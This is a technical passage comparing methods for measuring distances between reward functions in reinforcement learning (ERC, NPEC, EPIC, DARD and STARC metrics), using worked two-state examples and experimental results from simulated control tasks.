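Gleave and colleagues compare EPIC with two simpler measures of their own. One, episode return correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. Earlier researchers had plotted the returns under one reward against those under another, and ERC reduces such a plot to a number. ERC requires no canonicalization if all episodes start in the same state. Shaping only subtracts the starting state's potential from the return of an infinite episode, so it shifts every return by the same constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. Finite episodes must also all end in the same state after the same number of steps, or end in states with zero potential.

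The trouble starts when the starting state varies. These are the returns of the four deterministic policies from both states of the example:

| Policy | A and B, from state 0 | A, from state 1 | B, from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in 0, stay in 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Switch in both | 4/3 | 2/3 | −10/3 |
| Stay in both | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Stay in 0, switch in 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The ERC distance between A and B is 0 if all four runs start in state 0. It is also 0 if they all start in state 1, because each return under B is in that case 4 lower than under A. But if you pool the eight runs, the correlation falls to about 0.25 and the distance rises to 0.61. Most of the variation in returns under B then comes from the starting state, which the agent doesn't control.

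Shaping can change the ERC distance in this way to almost any value between 0 and 1. Adding a very large potential in state 1 to both A and C makes nearly all the variation in both returns come from the starting state, so the distance approaches 0. If the potential is added to A and subtracted from C, the distance approaches 1. Neither change affects which policy is best for either reward.

### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

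The other measure, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), handles shaping by searching all scaled and shaped versions of R₁ for the one closest to R₂. The distance can be L2 or another Lp distance, such as the average absolute difference.

NPEC searches over versions of R₁ alone, because if it searched over versions of both rewards, scaling both toward zero would make the distance as small as you like. The distance it finds still depends on the scale of R₂, so NPEC divides it by the distance from R₂ to the nearest reward that consists only of shaping. The result is between 0 and 1, and equivalent rewards have distance 0.

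However, NPEC is not always symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, one action that leaves the agent where it is, and no discounting, so shaping has no effect. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. The distance is the average absolute difference, and both rewards have size 1, so dividing by size changes nothing. Halving the first reward gives 0 and 1, which differs from the second reward by an average of 0.5. No other scale does better, so NPEC is 0.5 in this direction. It is 1 in the opposite direction, because any multiple of the second reward differs from the first by an average of at least 1.

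NPEC is also poor at distinguishing rewards that are far apart. With squared errors, which Gleave and colleagues use in their experiments, A is at the maximum distance of 1 from both C and −A, because the search can do no better than shrink A toward zero. EPIC gives 0.707 for C and 1 for −A, so it separates a reward unrelated to A from A's opposite. Similarly, in the grid experiments, NPEC put a reward called Penalty between 0.98 and 1 from all the others, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

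The biggest practical problem is the search. It can be exact in a small environment, but in a large one Gleave and colleagues had to train a neural network to represent the potential while also adjusting the scale and a constant. They found that training converged reliably only if the scale and the constant started close to their best values. A search that stops too early overestimates the distance it is minimizing. Because NPEC is the ratio of two such distances, the NPEC estimate can be too high or too low.

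### Results on simulated control tasks

PointMass is a simple simulated task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues wrote three rewards for it, each with and without a penalty on squared acceleration. The sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the goal, the dense reward is a shaped version of the sparse one, and the magnitude reward is minus the distance to the goal. The coverage distribution came from an agent that acted at random.

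The sparse and dense rewards are equivalent if both include the penalty or both leave it out, so a correct method should give a distance of zero between them. The EPIC estimates for these pairs were below 0.001. NPEC gave 0.58 for an equivalent pair, and ERC gave 0.56.

The two errors have different causes. The true NPEC distance between equivalent rewards is zero, so all of the 0.58 comes from the search. More computation might reduce it, and the 95% confidence intervals, up to about 0.3 wide, show that the estimates were unstable. The ERC error comes from the random starting positions in PointMass. The ERC intervals were less than 0.02 wide despite this error, and more episodes would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

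Gleave and colleagues repeated the comparison on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. NPEC did worse here, often exceeding its theoretical maximum of 1. ERC gave reasonable results, because the rewards for these robots all have similar shaping.

For Hopper, ERC gave more information than EPIC. Each reward was for either running or doing backflips, either forward or backward. The EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflip reward was about 0.71, regardless of direction. The ERC distance was smaller when both rewarded movement in the same direction. This similarity matters to an engineer who mainly wants the robot to move forward, but the EPIC distances don't reflect it.

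A likely reason is that EPIC compares rewards one transition at a time, while ERC adds up the rewards over an episode. In the two-state example, rewards A and C have an EPIC distance of 0.707. Over the four deterministic policies, their ERC distance is 0.94 if the agent starts in state 0 and 0.35 if it starts in state 1, because staying put, the best policy for C, is bad under A only from state 0. The EPIC distance can't show this difference because it does not depend on the starting state.

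Gleave and colleagues find ERC attractive in some cases, partly because it is easy to implement, but warn against using it alone when rewards may differ by shaping. Computing it separately for each starting state can reduce the risk, but this is practical only if there are few starting states. The episodes must also either run long enough for discounting to make the final potential negligible or satisfy the conditions on how they end.

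### Rewards on impossible transitions

Canonicalization draws states and actions independently, so it evaluates the reward function on transitions that the environment never produces, and these values affect the distance. Hand-written rewards are a favorable test for EPIC because a formula usually gives a sensible value for any transition, while a learned reward may not.

Take the copy of A that differs from it only by an extra 1,000 on the impossible transition (0, stay, 1). The extra 1,000 enters m(0), which rises from 0.5 to 250.5, and m̄ rises to 125.5. On the four transitions that are possible, the canonical values of the copy are:

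- 0→0: 0 − 250.5 + 125.25 − 62.75 = −188
- 0→1: 1 − 250.5 + 0.25 − 62.75 = −312
- 1→0: 0 − 0.5 + 125.25 − 62.75 = 62
- 1→1: 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 62.75 = −62

With a coverage distribution that gives these four transitions equal weight, the correlation with the canonical version of A is −0.44 and the EPIC distance is 0.85. The copy is therefore farther from A than C is under EPIC. Restricting the coverage distribution to possible transitions does not help, because canonicalization still uses the impossible one.

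Gleave and colleagues include such transitions deliberately, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where the reward is later used. They also work out how much a single bad value can do. If the reward for taking action u in state x and arriving in x′ changes by λ, the adjustment that canonicalization makes to any transition changes by at most

λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′),

where the probabilities come from the state and action distributions. Here that is 1,000 × 1.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 312.5. With 100 equally likely states and 10 equally likely actions, it would be about 1. They therefore recommend broad distributions, which limit the influence of any one transition.

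This protects against a few bad values, but a neural network may be wrong on most of the transitions that never appeared in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC relies on the learned reward for these transitions. Choosing realistic states does not prevent this. In the first version of their paper, Gleave and colleagues drew the states for PointMass and the two robots from a standard normal distribution. The later version uses states from the coverage distribution, which an agent has visited, but still pairs them at random. In PointMass, such a pair may put the agent on one side of the goal at one moment and far away on the other side at the next.

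Jenner and colleagues propose a different canonical reward that avoids the problem. It is the shaped version of R with the smallest L2 norm over the possible transitions. If those transitions have equal weight, the rewards on the transitions out of each state add up to γ times the sum of the rewards on the transitions into it. A, B and the copy with the extra 1,000 all have the canonical reward −0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6. For C it is still 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, so A and C remain 0.707 apart.

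Finding the potential directly requires you to know which transitions are possible and solve a system of equations with one unknown for every state. EPIC only needs averages of the reward function, which you can estimate from samples even when there are too many states to list.

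## Computing DARD when the environment's dynamics are known

A home robot never teleports across a room, so the training data for its reward model contains no such transition. Wulfe and colleagues expect the reward the model assigns to it to be arbitrarily wrong. EPIC still uses such values because it removes shaping by combining states and actions at random. In the two-state example, a copy of A with one bad value on an impossible transition had an EPIC distance of 0.85 from A. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) replaces the random combinations with next states from a model of the environment.

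### Drawing next states from a transition model

For a transition (s, a, s′), DARD tries random actions A in both states. The transition model gives a next state S′ for each action in s and a next state S″ for each action in s′. The transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)].

The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between two transformed rewards over the coverage distribution. Wulfe and colleagues choose the actions for S′ and S″ separately in their sampling formula, and reuse the action that led to S″ in the last term. They spread the actions densely over the whole action space because a policy in training may try any action.

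Shaping with a potential Φ changes all four terms:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)] |

The amounts that shaping adds to the terms sum to zero. DARD's last term, unlike EPIC's, varies with s and s′, so the next states in DARD can depend on s and s′ too. The proof makes no assumption about the transition model, so DARD removes shaping completely even when the model is badly wrong.

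In the two-state example, a random action is equally likely to lead from either state to state 0 or state 1. For rewards that depend only on the current and next states, DARD therefore uses the same averages as EPIC and gives the same distances, 0 between A and B and 0.707 between A and C. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever every state can follow every other under every action.

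### The term that still uses unreal transitions

If the transition model is accurate, the averages over (s, A, S′) and (s′, A, S″) contain only possible transitions. The last term can include impossible ones, because S″ is a successor of s′, not of S′. Wulfe and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a line that can move at most 1 unit per step. For the transition from 1 to 2, S′ lies between 0 and 2, and S″ lies between 1 and 3. If all moves are equally likely, half of the pairs (S′, S″) are more than 1 unit apart. The longest jump is 3 units, from 0 to 3, while EPIC may pair states from opposite ends of the line.

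Using a true successor of S′ in the last term would avoid these jumps, but the successor's potential would not cancel that of S″, so shaping would affect the distance again. SRRD, a later method, adds further terms to deal with the potentials that don't cancel.

The damage depends on how the reward behaves just outside its training data. The two-state environment is an extreme case because it has no short jumps. In the copy of A with an extra 1,000 on the impossible transition (0, stay, 1), none of the draws in the last term land on this transition if s′ is 0, but a quarter do if s′ is 1, which changes the transformed reward by −0.5 × 250 = −125.

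| Transformed reward | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy with the extra 1,000 | −0.5 | −124.5 | −0.5 | −124.5 |

The correlation is −1, so the DARD distance is 1, which is even worse than EPIC's 0.85. DARD therefore depends on the learned reward extrapolating sensibly over short distances. A neural network may well do this in a physical environment, where nearby states look similar.

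### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent accelerates in two dimensions to reach a goal without hitting balls that move around at random. If two states are picked at random, every ball teleports between the first and the second. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target, and all its joints change at once between two randomly picked states.

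They compared six rewards with the true one:

- the true reward itself, as a check;
- a shaped version of it, with a potential based on the distance to the goal;
- a "feasibility" reward, equal to the shaped reward on possible transitions and to random noise on impossible ones;
- a regression model, which is a neural network fitted to values of the shaped reward;
- a shuffled regression model, fitted to the same reward on random combinations of states and actions like those that EPIC uses;
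- a preference model, fitted to comparisons between pieces of runs, with labels based on the true return.

The coverage distribution came from either a policy that acts at random or an expert policy. For DARD's transition model, the researchers assumed constant velocities in Bouncing Balls and used the simulator itself in Reacher. They also trained a policy on each reward and scored that policy with the true reward. All results are averages over five random seeds, with the whole process repeated from data collection onward for each seed.

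These are the results for Bouncing Balls:

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.601 | 12.2 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 11.9 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 12.0 |
| Preference | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 10.8 |

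The policy trained on the regression model does as well as the one trained on the shaped reward. The model's DARD distance from the true reward is 0.028, but its EPIC distance is 0.690, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05. The EPIC distance is probably high because EPIC uses combinations that were missing from the model's training data. The shuffled model learned from the same reward, but its training data included those combinations, and its EPIC distance is only 0.014.

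Shuffled training worked here because a formula supplied the reward for every impossible transition. It would be harder to use in place of DARD when people supply the rewards, because they would struggle to assign one to an impossible transition such as a robot teleporting.

Two features of this test limit what we can conclude from it. Wulfe and colleagues gave the networks inputs that make errors on impossible transitions likely, including squared differences between positions in s and s′. Also, training on the true reward gives the lowest return in the table, even though its distance is zero. The agent receives this reward only near the goal, which makes it harder to learn from than the shaped reward and the models fitted to it.

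The Reacher networks received the plain state, action and next state, so they are a fairer test of EPIC:

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 0.529 | 0.221 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 82.3 |
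| Preference | 0.064 | 0.251 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 32.8 |

With random coverage, EPIC gives the preference model a smaller distance from the true reward than the regression model (0.165 against 0.182), although the preference model's policy earns less than half as much. The standard errors are 0.004 and 0.011, so this order could be due to chance, and the safer conclusion is that EPIC did not distinguish the good reward from the bad one. DARD ranks the two models correctly. Its difference is smaller, at 0.014, but its standard errors are only about 0.002.

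The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret than the order. With random coverage, the two regression models' distances from the true reward differ by 0.019, and their returns are almost equal. The preference model's distance differs from the regression model's by only 0.014, but its return is 50 lower. With expert coverage, the regression model's DARD distance is 0.184, although its policy matches the one trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues attribute the gap between the two regression models to the unreal transitions in DARD's last term, so these transitions cause some error in practice.

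"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" also tests a wider range of rewards in Reacher, with 128 generated by giving random weights to the distance from the target, the size of the action and a bonus for reaching the target. Rewards at a small DARD distance from the true reward generally led to high returns. The main factor was the sign of the bonus, because a negative bonus teaches the arm to avoid the target. Some rewards at a small distance led to poor policies because their signal was too sparse for the available training time. Others were far from the true reward because they barely penalized large actions, but they still led to good policies because the arm used large actions for only a few steps before settling at the target. Since all 128 rewards came from a formula, this experiment provides little evidence about the errors that learned rewards make outside their training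 data.

### Learning the transition model

A simulator or simple physical rule is often unavailable, so Wulfe and colleagues repeated the tests with transition models learned from the random policy's data, a version they call DARD-L. The model for Bouncing Balls predicts how far each ball will move, and the model for Reacher predicts the change in the arm's state. Both models need to predict only one step ahead, so errors don't build up over a long run.

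In Bouncing Balls, DARD-L puts the regression model at 0.029 and the preference model at 0.108 with random coverage, almost the same as DARD. The Reacher results with random coverage are close too. With expert coverage, they differ more:

| Reward in Reacher, expert coverage | DARD | DARD-L |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled regression | 0.130 | 0.100 |
| Regression | 0.184 | 0.143 |
| Preference | 0.251 | 0.210 |

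The order is still right, but the smaller distances come from errors in the learned transition model. The expert keeps the arm's tip near the target, where a small movement can gain or lose the bonus. The transition model predicted movements that were too large, because its training loss gave little weight to movements close to zero. As a result, many predicted positions were clearly outside the bonus zone, and the learned rewards were more accurate outside it.

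Even with a poor transition model, DARD gives a distance of zero between two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale. But a model that predicts impossible next states can produce a nonzero distance between rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. A poor model can also hide a real difference. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because its training data contains so few. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a distance of zero. Collisions in the coverage data would still reveal the difference, because the first term of the transformation is the reward on the observed transition.

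### When neighboring transitions have similar rewards

DARD subtracts the rewards of nearby transitions from each reward. If these are almost equal, little remains except noise.

Suppose an agent on a line gets a reward equal to its current position. Positions in the data have a standard deviation of 1, and each step moves the agent by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. A learned reward matches the true one except for independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This noise would hardly affect a policy, because moving to a higher position raises the reward at every later step. But the current position cancels in DARD's transformation, leaving γ times the difference between the actual and average next positions, which is never more than 0.01. With γ close to 1, the correlation between the two transformed rewards falls to about 0.5, and the DARD distance is about 0.5.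 EPIC's canonical reward keeps the whole next position, so its distance is about 0.005. If the steps were five times as long, the DARD distance would fall to about 0.17.

Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in Point Maze, where the agent has to move around a wall to a goal. They compared a regression model with the true reward, first with the original time step and then with one five times as long:

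| Time step | Coverage | DARD | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | random | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| Original | expert | 0.480 | 0.034 |
| Five times as long | random | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Five times as long | expert | 0.048 | 0.025 |

With the original time step, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the policy trained on the true reward, so part of the distance may reflect a real fault in the learned reward. But in the same maze, Gleave and colleagues trained a regression model whose policy had a return of −5.5, almost matching the −5.2 they got with the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues could not reproduce that result exactly.

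EPIC works well in Point Maze because the true reward does not depend on the next state and the learned models depend on it very little, so impossible next states barely distort the distances. Gleave and colleagues found EPIC distances of 0.036 for the regression model and 0.069 for a preference model with random coverage. Two rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and the policies trained on them did far worse.

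Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only where at least some neighboring transitions have clearly different rewards. They changed Reacher to meet this condition by adding the bonus and lengthening the interval between states. This is a reason for caution about the claim in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that DARD is more predictive than EPIC, which the survey makes without mentioning Point Maze. DARD's advantage also nearly disappears when the rewards aren't learned, so that there are no training data to extrapolate beyond. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards in small random environments, and the correlation with regret was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

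### When the dynamics change

DARD also assumes that the transition model will still hold where the agent is used. Suppose a warehouse robot learns its reward while a door is locked. A transition model fitted during this period never predicts that the robot will go through the door, so DARD mostly ignores the reward for doing so. If someone later unlocks the door, the robot may go to different rooms under two rewards with a small DARD distance. EPIC includes impossible transitions for this reason.

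A user who expects the change can give DARD a transition model with the door open. DARD then evaluates the learned reward on transitions outside its training data, as EPIC does, but here errors on those transitions matter because the robot will be able to make them.

### A transformation that can change the policy ordering

Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's transformed reward, unlike EPIC's canonical one, is not always a shaped version of the original. Shaping adds a function of s and a function of s′, but DARD's last term can depend jointly on s and s′. They consider it unclear whether a reward and its transformed version rank policies the same way.

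The two-state example shows that they need not. The copy of A with the extra 1,000 gives the same ranking of policies as A. But its transformed version gives −0.5 for arriving in state 0 and −124.5 for arriving in state 1, so the best policy is now to stay in state 0.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that applying the transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once. In this example, the second application changes −0.5 to 62 and −124.5 to −187. Applying EPIC's transformation a second time changes nothing.

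Their most serious concern is that Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD, so some rewards that are close under DARD might lead to very different returns. The same copy of A and −A are such a pair. The transformed version of −A is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, which has a correlation of 1 with the transformed copy, so the DARD distance between the copy and −A is zero over the four possible transitions. Yet the best policy for the copy moves to state 1 and stays there, which from state 0 earns the lowest possible return under −A. A regret bound that shrinks to zero with the DARD distance therefore can't hold for all rewards if the coverage includes only possible transitions.

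This failure requires an extra reward greater than 8, which is a large error when all the rewards on possible transitions are 0 or 1. The learned rewards in Bouncing Balls and Reacher showed no errors that extreme, but DARD offers no guarantee against them.

### Does the three-state counterexample hold?

Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD is not complete, which means it can be large even when the worst-case regret is low. Their counterexample has three states in a cycle, and both actions move the agent to the next state. The two rewards being compared are zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy has zero return under both rewards, so the distance should be zero.

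The result depends on the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with s and s′ drawn independently. If the draws are uniform, two thirds of the transitions compared are impossible, and the distance is about 0.998 with their γ of 0.9.

Wulfe and colleagues instead take their transitions from runs of a policy. On these transitions, every term of the transformation is zero, because all actions in s lead to s′, so S′ is always s′, and the last term uses only the possible transition from s′ to S″. Both transformed rewards are therefore zero everywhere, and their correlation is undefined. A program could reasonably report a distance of zero in this case, so the counterexample no longer works when the transitions come from real runs.

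DARD is still incomplete with such coverage. The reward function A and its copy rank all policies alike, but their distance over the four possible transitions is 1. Here the two actions lead to different states, so S′ need not equal s′, and the last term can include the reward of an impossible transition.

DARD is incomplete even without a strange value on an impossible transition, because it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. Suppose switching from state 0 fails one time in five. Then A ranks all policies the same way as the redistributed reward that gives 0 for a success and 4 for a failure. The DARD distance between these two rewards is about 0.77 when coverage is equal across the four state-action pairs and next states are drawn from the true probabilities.

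## Building a STARC metric

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S′-redistribution. In a short workshop paper, *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) criticized both methods as ad hoc designs that handle only some of the relevant transformations and fail badly in some settings. They proposed a general class of distances, with EPIC as a special case, so that designers could work from principles. A year later, they published the STARC family with Motwani, Farnik and Abate. EPIC is not a STARC metric, because a STARC metric must remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping.

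### Three parts to choose

A STARC metric works in three steps, and the user chooses one part for each:

1. Canonicalize both rewards with a function c that removes shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical reward by its size, as measured by a norm n. This removes scale.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are with a metric m.

The standardized reward is s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)), and the distance between R₁ and R₂ is m(s(R₁), s(R₂)). If all policies are equally good under R, c(R) is zero everywhere and s(R) is set to c(R) without dividing, so the STARC distance is defined even where the EPIC distance is not.

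Skalse and colleagues set three conditions on the canonicalization function c. The canonical reward may differ from the original only by shaping and S′-redistribution, so both rewards give the same ranking of policies. Two rewards must have the same canonical version exactly when they differ only by those two changes. Finally, c must be linear, so the canonical version of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical versions, and multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies its canonical version by the same constant.

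Without linearity or a similar condition, the second step can fail. Suppose c gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 for reward A of the two-state example, as EPIC's canonicalization does. If we change c so that it also adds a fixed shaping term of 0, 2, −4, −2 to every result, the first two conditions still hold. But A now becomes −0.5, 2.5, −4.5, −1.5, while 2A becomes −1, 3, −5, −1. Neither result is a multiple of the other, so dividing each by its size cannot make them equal, and the distance between A and 2A is positive. In a 2025 post, Skalse describes linearity as a convenience for the proofs that could probably be dropped with some effort.

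A norm is a measure of size that is zero only for the zero reward, doubles when the reward doubles, and satisfies the triangle inequality. Here n only has to be a norm on canonical rewards, so some measures that are not norms on the full set of rewards are also allowed.

The metric m has to be admissible, meaning it always lies between two fixed positive multiples of some norm's distance. The angle between two rewards is admissible, although it is not a norm. For rewards of length 1, the angle in radians is between 1 and about 1.57 times the L2 distance. The square root of the L2 distance is a metric but is not admissible, because its ratio to the L2 distance grows without limit as the rewards get closer. For example, it turns a distance of 0.0001 into 0.01. The post advises readers to think of m simply as a norm.

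Many combinations meet these conditions, and every one is a STARC metric with the family's guarantees about policy ordering and regret.

### Value-adjusted leveling

The easiest canonicalization to compute is value-adjusted leveling (VAL). Pick any policy π and use it for every reward. Let V be its value function under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state after taking action a in state s.

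To see that shaping cancels, recall that shaping with a potential Φ lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s). The reward itself changes by γΦ(S′) − Φ(s), the term −V(s) rises by Φ(s), and γV(S′) falls by γΦ(S′). The total change is

γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(S′) = 0.

This holds for each possible next state separately, so shaping would cancel even without the average. The average removes the effect of S′-redistribution, which by definition leaves the expected reward of every state-action pair unchanged. V depends only on those expected rewards, so it doesn't change either.

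The result is the advantage of action a, which measures how much better or worse a is than π's usual behavior in state s. The term E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] is the expected return from taking a once and then following π, and V(s) is the expected return from following π from the start. The advantage is the difference between the two.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, let π choose both actions with equal probability. Under A and C, the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step from either state, so V is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 in both states. B adds potential shaping to A, with a potential of 4 in state 1, so its value is 1 − 4 = −3 in state 1 and 1 in the other state.

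| Reward | V(0) | V(1) | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For instance, B's value for 1→0 is −4 + 3 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The canonical rewards of A and C both have an L2 norm of 1 if the squares are summed over the four transitions. They differ by 1 on the two transitions out of state 0 and agree on the others, so the L2 distance between them is √2, about 1.414. The distance between A and B is 0.

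The copy of A with an extra 1,000 on the impossible transition (0, stay, 1) also has distance 0 from A, compared with 0.85 under EPIC and 1 under DARD. The reward on that transition does not affect VAL, because V and the average over S′ use only next states that can occur.

### The policy behind V

Any fixed policy gives a valid canonicalization, but the choice affects the distances. Under the uniform policy, A is equally far from C and from −C, at 1.41. If π is instead the best policy for A, which switches in state 0 and stays in state 1, the canonical version of A becomes (−1, 0, −1, 0) and that of C becomes (0.5, 0, −1.5, 0). The distance from A to C then falls to 1.05, and the distance to −C rises to 1.70.

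The new order would mislead someone whose agent starts in state 0. The best policy for C then has a normalized regret of 1 under A, while the best policy for −C keeps switching and has a regret of only 1/3. The distance doesn't take the starting state into account, and a policy that strongly favors some actions gives some differences more weight than others. A uniform policy seems the safer default, and Skalse and colleagues used it in their experiments because it explores and its values are easy to estimate.

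They add that V could come from a different environment, designed to make V easy to compute. Shaping would still cancel, whatever the transition probabilities are, but S′-redistribution might not. Suppose you compute V in a version of the two-state environment where stay leads from state 0 to state 1 half the time. The extra 1,000 in the copy of A then raises the values of the two states by about 333 and 111. The L2 distance between A and the copy becomes 1.41 instead of 0, although the two still rank all policies alike in the original environment. To remove both kinds of difference, V has to come from the environment in which you are comparing the rewards.

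### The smallest equivalent reward

A canonicalization can also represent each group of equivalent rewards by its smallest member. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization c minimal for a norm if, for every reward R, c(R) has the smallest norm among the rewards that differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

The L2 norm has exactly one minimal canonicalization, and it is an orthogonal projection. A reward is a point in a space with one dimension for every triple (s, a, s′). The rewards that shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from zero form a linear subspace. Every reward splits in exactly one way into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it. Minimal canonicalization keeps the second part because, by Pythagoras' theorem, adding any nonzero reward from the subspace would make it longer. The same argument works for weighted L2 norms, but Skalse and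 colleagues do not settle whether other norms have a unique minimal canonicalization.

In the two-state example, impossible transitions and shaping account for six of the eight dimensions, leaving a plane. (In general, |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions remain, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.) The minimal version of A is zero on the impossible transitions and −0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6 on the possible ones. Jenner and colleagues' method in *Calculus on MDPs* gives the same values on the possible transitions, because redistribution cannot change them when every action has only one possible outcome. The squares of the minimal version's values add up to 0.8, compared with 1 for VAL's version, and the L2 distance between A and C is again 1.414.

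The two canonicalizations differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an attempt to switch succeeds four times in five and has an average reward of 0.8. Leaving shaping aside, VAL assigns 0.8 to both success and failure. The other canonicalization assigns the smallest pair of rewards with the same average, which is about 0.94 for success and 0.24 for failure, in proportion to their probabilities.

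Minimal canonicalization gives tighter regret bounds and is convenient in proofs. It is much harder to compute than VAL, and Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they judged that it would take too much computation.

### Choosing how to measure size and distance

Once a norm has divided out the scale, each reward in the two-state example lies on a closed curve around the origin of the plane. With the L2 norm the curve is a circle, on which A and C are a quarter turn apart and A and −A are opposite each other. The L1 norm adds up absolute values and turns the circle into a diamond. The L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value and turns it into a square. With VAL, the uniform policy and the same norm for both steps, the distances are:

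| Norm | A to B | A to C | A to −A |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| L2 | 0 | 1.414 | 2 |
| L∞ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under L∞, C is as far from A as the exact opposite of A is, because L∞ measures only the largest difference and ignores that A and C have the same best action in state 1.

The gap between the best and worst policy's return can also serve as the norm in the second step. It is a norm on canonical rewards but not on all rewards, because it is zero for a reward that consists only of shaping. The canonical version of such a reward is zero everywhere, so the zero reward is the only canonical reward with a gap of zero. The gap also obeys the triangle inequality, since the best return under the sum of two rewards can't exceed the sum of their best returns, and the worst return can't be lower than the sum of their worst. Dividing by this gap gives every reward a range of returns of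 exactly 1, which puts regret on the same scale for all of them. However, computing the gap requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward, which is much of the work that a direct comparison is supposed to avoid.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, choose minimal canonicalization, the L2 norm, and half the L2 distance for their STARC metric. Halving makes the distance range from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. A reward under which all policies are equal is 0.5 away from every reward under which they are not. Skalse and Abate also say that unrelated (orthogonal) rewards are about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives √2/2, or 0.707, which is half the distance between A and C. On this scale, a distance of about 0.7, not 0.5, therefore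 indicates that two rewards are unrelated.

### When EPIC gives the same answer

EPIC's distance between A and C is also 0.707, which is no coincidence. EPIC subtracts m(s), the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are random and independent. In the two-state example, the uniform policy makes both next states equally likely from either state, and the rewards depend only on the current and next states. Each step from s therefore earns m(s) on average and leads to a state drawn from EPIC's own state distribution. If m̄ is the average of m over states, then

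V(s) = m(s) + γm̄/(1 − γ),

and so

−V(s) + γV(s′) = −m(s) + γm(s′) − γm̄,

which is exactly the adjustment that EPIC makes. Every action also has a certain outcome, so VAL's average over S′ changes nothing. The canonical rewards are then identical, and EPIC's Pearson distance is half the normalized L2 distance between them.

Few real environments meet these conditions, and a little randomness is enough to make the methods give different results. For example, the switch from state 0 might fail one time in five. The redistributed reward then gives 0 for a successful switch and 4 for a failed one, and equals A everywhere else. Both rewards average 0.8 per attempt, so V is the same under both, at about 0.84 in state 0 and 0.95 in state 1. VAL turns both into −0.42 for staying in state 0, 0.42 for trying to leave it, 0.53 for staying in state 1 and −0.53 for leaving it, so the STARC distance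 between them is 0.

EPIC ignores the failure rate. With uniform distributions, m(0) is 0.5 under A and 1.25 under the redistributed reward. The correlation between the canonical rewards is −0.25, which gives a distance of 0.79. EPIC thus places the redistributed reward farther from A than C is, even though an agent could use the redistributed reward in place of A without any loss.

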